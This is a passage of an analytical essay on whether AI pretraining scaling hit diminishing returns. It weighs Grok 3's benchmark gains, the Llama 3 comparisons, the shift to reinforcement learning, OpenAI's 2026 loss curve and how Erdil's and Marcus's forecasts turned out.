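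Comparing Grok 2 with Grok 3 doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because xAI's methods improved too. Erdil conceded that this probably made his case "slightly overstated", since xAI was catching up with the best labs. His high-end estimate is that efficiency doubles every five months, so methods would have improved by a factor of roughly 2.3 in the six months between the two releases. Combined with ten times the compute, that makes a 23-fold gain, of which compute contributed nearly three-quarters on a logarithmic scale. If xAI was catching up so quickly that its methods improved tenfold, compute contributed only half. xAI was also training its models on reasoning problems by then, and some of that work may have raised Grok 3's scores even with reasoning switched off.

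Mertens and colleagues give another reason for caution. Within the major developers, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into MMLU-Pro performance 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th percentile. That is more than the factor by which compute grew from Grok 2 to Grok 3. They nonetheless attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, using data up to March 2025. This is good evidence that scale had driven progress until then, but their model assumes the same return to compute at every size, so it can't show whether returns were falling for the largest models.

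### The Llama 3 family

A cleaner test compares models that differ in little besides training compute. Meta trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same amount of text, 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model used about nine times as much training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists scores for the base models, before any training in how to answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the smaller model scored 66.5 percent and the larger 79.2 percent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, they scored 38.4 and 52.4 percent.

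tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, extended the idea to eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so the post assumes that its methods changed little in between, and fits a trend of benchmark scores against pretraining compute.

In the Llama 3 family, about nine times the compute raised scores by 13 or 14 points on two ordinary tests. Grok 3's gains over Grok 2, on a different set of tests, ranged from 4 to 25 points and don't look like a break from that pattern. But the largest Llama 3 model used about a twelfth of Grok 3's compute, so the Llama results would not show a weakening that began above that size.

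### Opposite readings of Grok 3

Alberto Romero (2025), in *Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson*, saw the launch as a triumph for scale. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation tend, in the long run, to beat methods built on human insight. Romero contrasted xAI with DeepSeek, which had fewer chips and had to optimize everything it could. He reasoned that xAI had mostly used more hardware and had caught up with companies that had started years earlier, though he admitted that he didn't know how much xAI had changed the model's design. He also wrote that companies had already found that simply making models larger brought diminishing returns, and had turned to reinforcement learning and test-time compute. His case shows that a rich newcomer can catch up by buying more hardware, but not that each increase in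 computation still improves models as much as it used to.

Ethan Mollick wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that Grok 3 was the first test of whether the scaling law would hold for a new generation of models, and "it seems that it did," because Grok 3 had the highest benchmark scores of any base model. He expected ten times the compute to bring a linear gain, so he was looking only for a steady rise. A record score shows that gains hadn't stopped, but a model could set a record and still fall below the predicted curve. Mollick first counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week after Grok 3, as a second model of the new generation, but he corrected the post after Anthropic told him it had used too little compute to qualify. Since he found the two models similar on benchmarks, the pair became an example of better methods making up for less compute.

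Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, took Grok 3 as a sign that scaling still helped performance "but maybe not on costs". He thought scale was the simplest explanation for the result, but acknowledged that other techniques might have produced most of it. He compared Grok 3 to Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which had beaten the much smaller Llama 3 70B but was adopted slowly because the improvement wasn't worth the extra cost to users.

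Replying to Romero on Hacker News, bccdee argued that the same facts supported the opposite conclusion. If xAI had used more compute than even OpenAI could and had only matched its rivals, bccdee said, that was evidence that extreme scaling was a dead end. Another user objected that the published scores showed Grok 3 clearly ahead. bccdee answered that the margin was small and the sample of tests limited.

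Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Romero was asking whether money and chips could produce a leading model, and Lambert was asking whether the result was worth its price. Marcus wrote his Fortune essay largely for investors, and Lambert is closer to him than to Romero on whether the price was justified. In a passage that Willison (2024) posted in December 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also acknowledged that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, though he thought reasoning methods had more than made up for it.

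In that essay, Marcus also read the industry's price war as a sign of a plateau, arguing that every company knew the same recipe and none had made a real leap. Erdil attributed the models' similarity to compute. Apart from Grok 3, he wrote, the leading models available had used about as much as GPT-4 or less, so none showed whether the recipe still worked at a larger scale. Companies had reason to wait before training larger models, because methods kept improving and the same compute would achieve more later. A $300 million training run also required at least $3 billion of hardware up front.

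### Prediction and reliability

Marcus could accept every score above and still keep his position. He had argued since 2022 that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he granted that scaling "has undeniably helped", but maintained that it had solved none of the problems he had named. On this view, a scaling law could hold perfectly while models kept inventing facts, and the errors he found in Grok 3 are to be expected.

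The available tests support him in part. With reasoning off, the smaller Grok 3 mini answered 21.7 percent of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, about half as many as Grok 3, but on MMLU-Pro the two were only a point apart. A larger model seems to remember many more facts, though xAI hasn't said how much compute the mini model took or how its training differed. A count of correct answers also doesn't show how often a model makes something up instead of admitting it doesn't know. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the larger Llama 3 model scored 45.6 percent, barely above the smaller one's 44.0, despite using nine times the compute. These were base models, which imitate the text they learned from, including its misconceptions, and developers try to correct that in later training. Relying on later training in this way is close to Marcus's own view that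 scale needs help from other methods.

However, this reply weakens Marcus's launch-night argument, which cited "slightly better" results. If benchmark scores don't measure what matters, a small lead in them is weak evidence that scaling has failed. He could drop the scores and rely only on the errors, but to show shrinking returns that way, he would need to know how often Grok 2 and Grok 3 made things up when given the same questions. Neither he nor xAI published such a comparison at the launch.

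## Pretraining after Grok 3, from GPT-4.5 to the models of late 2026

Grok 3 was one model, from a company whose methods may have lagged, so the large models that followed it are a better test. They are evidence on whether AI stopped improving and, separately, whether scaling up pretraining stopped helping. Developers have other ways to improve a model, so pretraining gains could have stalled while AI kept improving.

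### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after xAI's livestream. It was large and costly, answered without a long chain of reasoning, and disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 was likely also an attempt to build GPT-5. Marcus had inferred something similar from its name two weeks before the release, probably correctly.

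In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that neither Grok 3 nor GPT-4.5 seemed that much better than models trained with far less compute. He thought Grok 3 appeared to be smaller than the best size for its compute, probably because a smaller model is cheaper to run and to train with RL. He found GPT-4.5 substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but thought OpenAI had probably not managed to apply RL effectively to a model that size. Most reports attributed the small gains to a shortage of good text, but Greenblatt thought the evidence would also fit low returns from training on text of reasonable quality.

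Meta's Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025. Marcus (2025), in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, quoted the machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov, who observed that 2 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens hadn't made a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models. Marcus concluded that "scaling has run out". But Burkov's comparison shows how much reasoning training helps. Measuring the effect of the extra pretraining would require comparing Llama 4 with a smaller model that also lacked a reasoning mode.

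GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. Epoch puts the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than its figure for Grok 3. xAI's launch chart showed about as much compute going into RL as into pretraining. That is hard to square with Epoch's total if the pretraining run was as large as Grok 3's, and both numbers rest on vague statements by xAI. Transformer reported that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Since much of the added effort went into RL, this is weak evidence about pretraining.

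### The case for a pause

Epoch AI attributes the retreat from giant pretraining runs to cost. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 103, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301. Epoch argues that once researchers had worked out how to train reasoning models, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch roughly estimates that a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining.

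OpenAI could in principle have done both. But RL on a very large model is slow and needs many experiments and purpose-made data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Chips were also scarce. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

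Transformer relied heavily on Epoch, so the two accounts are not independent. They also partly support Marcus. If RL was the better use of money in 2025, then merely adding data and compute was no longer the best way to improve a model, which is close to what he had written in Fortune. They differ from him on what would happen next. Epoch expected post-training to become expensive within about a year and OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

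### Ord on reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Toby Ord, the philosopher who had called the scaling laws poor but predictable, examined RL using the charts OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. In those charts, 100 times more test-time compute raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through RL alone would take 10,000 times more compute.

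Ord then converted this into generations of GPT. By published estimates, the 100-fold step between generations is equivalent to about 1,000 times more test-time compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute, so matching one generation would take a million times more RL compute.

Developers could afford this while RL was about 1 percent of the training bill. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had already reached that point with Grok 4 and that its rivals were close. He also thought pretraining had stalled, so he expected slower progress from compute and more dependence on long answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

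Ord's exchange rate is shaky because he derived it from one exam and from charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, then combined it with other rough estimates. Greenblatt had guessed in May that RL gains would follow a fairly smooth line, on a logarithmic scale of compute, for another two or three orders of magnitude. That is compatible with Ord's arithmetic, which is about how much compute each step along the line takes. Epoch agreed with Ord about when RL would get expensive. The main disagreement was over pretraining, which several people replied had only paused while RL caught up, with much larger data centers on the way.

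### OpenAI publishes its loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction error of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The models were measured before RL, using a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had held out for testing. Outsiders had lacked this kind of measurement when they argued about Grok 3.

The measure is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token gives

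log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token i. Lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This means the geometric mean of the probability that a new model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent in the second.

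The slow period is the best published evidence for Marcus's claim. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He writes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. Natural 20 (2026) reported that in April Pachocki himself had called the previous two years "surprisingly slow."

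The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released 14 months later. So although GPT-4.5 got a cool reception in February 2025, it was much better at prediction than the models around it, and the flat stretch mostly reflects models whose pretraining OpenAI hadn't expanded to GPT-4.5's scale. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger runs had stopped working, but it is compatible with Marcus's older point that better prediction doesn't guarantee a better product.

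The data don't show whether GPT-4.5 did as well as a scaling law would predict, because OpenAI plotted the error against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison, and it admits the test sample is small. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Since the sample is all code, a developer could lower the error just by putting more code into pretraining.

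### What drove the rebound

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the break in early 2026. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. After that it could put its spare chips to work. Spud became GPT-5.5, the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5 according to Kirkovska, in *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*. Mowshowitz dates the improvement slightly earlier, from GPT-5.3. If gw is right, Marcus correctly spotted a failure to scale in 2025, but it was a failure that engineers could repair.

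The acceleration may not have come from scaling alone, either. Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026, at half of 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had passed 10²⁷ but calls them dubious, and You expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027. Developers rarely disclose their compute, so one may have passed that mark without announcing it. Still, no public evidence shows a jump in compute large enough to explain a sevenfold acceleration by itself.

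Better data and methods probably explain a good part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of training recipes and text datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than any commercial training run.

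The coding company Magic published a rare recent plot of error against compute in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. It then used roughly ten times more compute, which lowered error by another 4 percent on private code, 6 percent on research papers and 9 percent on mathematics. More compute still brought modest gains, though at a scale hundreds of times smaller than Grok 3's.

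Other developers have disclosed less. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, its research lead Oriol Vinyals credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training and rejected the idea that scaling was over. He gave no breakdown, and a year later Mowshowitz was still calling on Google to publish its loss figures. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling-law study, released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The company's error also falls over time, and he writes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But a loss curve doesn't show how much of the gains in Claude Mythos or GPT-6 came from pretraining and how much came from RL.

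### Progress by late 2026

AI progress as a whole did not stall. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year on its combined index after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 35 points above Grok 3. The gain took 21 months, and would have taken almost six years at six points a year.

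RL explains much of this. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that large-scale RL might explain both speedups. This counts against Ord's expectation of a slowdown, though his estimate of RL's cost could still be right.

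The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, by contrast, has no matching break in the capability indices. To explain this, METR's researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model with a weaker base can keep up for a while by making better use of test-time compute.

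By then AI systems were doing research-level mathematics. In late November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One was a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have. The other was a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about the length of paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. AI systems did less well at ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office that month, none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's index.

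xAI didn't keep up. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. A company with some of the largest known training runs was still behind 21 months after Grok 3. This fits Erdil's view that xAI got less out of each operation than its best rivals did, although nobody outside the companies knows how much compute either of these two models took.

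### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Erdil and Marcus both made predictions in early 2025 that can now be checked. Erdil used Grok 3 to argue that progress would speed up as other companies made the same jump in compute. He gave median forecasts for the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems.

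| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil | 90% on SWE-bench Verified | About 81%, by Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Erdil | 75% on FrontierMath | Still about 52% in April 2026 |
| Erdil | New leading models use over ten times GPT-4's compute | Most used less than three times as much, as of September 2025 |
| Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus | Many companies with similar models and little lasting advantage | Broadly correct through 2025 |

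Erdil was too optimistic on both benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure comes from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, published almost four months after his deadline. A later audit corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*), so the figure may make his forecast look better or worse than it was. If many of those errors made the official answer wrong, a score of 75 percent may have been impossible on the original set.

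His third forecast, that a big jump in compute would drive the gains, matters more here. That jump mostly didn't happen in 2025 and models improved quickly anyway, so he was roughly right that they would progress but wrong about the cause.

Marcus wrote in April 2025 that all 25 of his predictions for the year seemed to be on track. The two in the table were correct, but they were safer than Erdil's. Both were compatible with very fast progress, so neither is much evidence about scaling.

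### Marcus since February 2025

In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that these systems did well partly because they could call tools such as a code interpreter, which follows explicit rules. He now used Grok as evidence for the hybrid systems he had been urging since at least 2020, as well as evidence against scaling.

Marcus returned to the older argument in his New York Times essay that September. He cited a hundredfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 4, which was xAI's own figure. Epoch's estimates suggest the increase was about 17-fold. If that is right, his claim of poor returns relied on a greatly exaggerated increase in training.

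Marcus's *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026) described Meta and xAI as two colossally expensive experiments that had failed. Meta's latest model was good but not great, and Musk had conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around". That concession does little to support the claim that scaling had stalled, because Musk was blaming the way he had built the company, and other companies were getting far better results from large runs. It does support Marcus's narrower claim that money and chips are not enough. By June he was also making an economic argument, comparing AI companies to airlines, which have high expenses, intense competition and small margins (Fortune, 2026).

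His view of tools has the most support. Reasoning models learn largely from tasks that a program can check, and the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture was checked in Lean, a proof checker that applies formal rules of logic. In both cases, symbolic software does work that a language model does unreliably. But RL adjusts the same neural network that pretraining produced, and a code interpreter is only as useful as the code the network writes for it. Tools also can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026, because log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text without tools.
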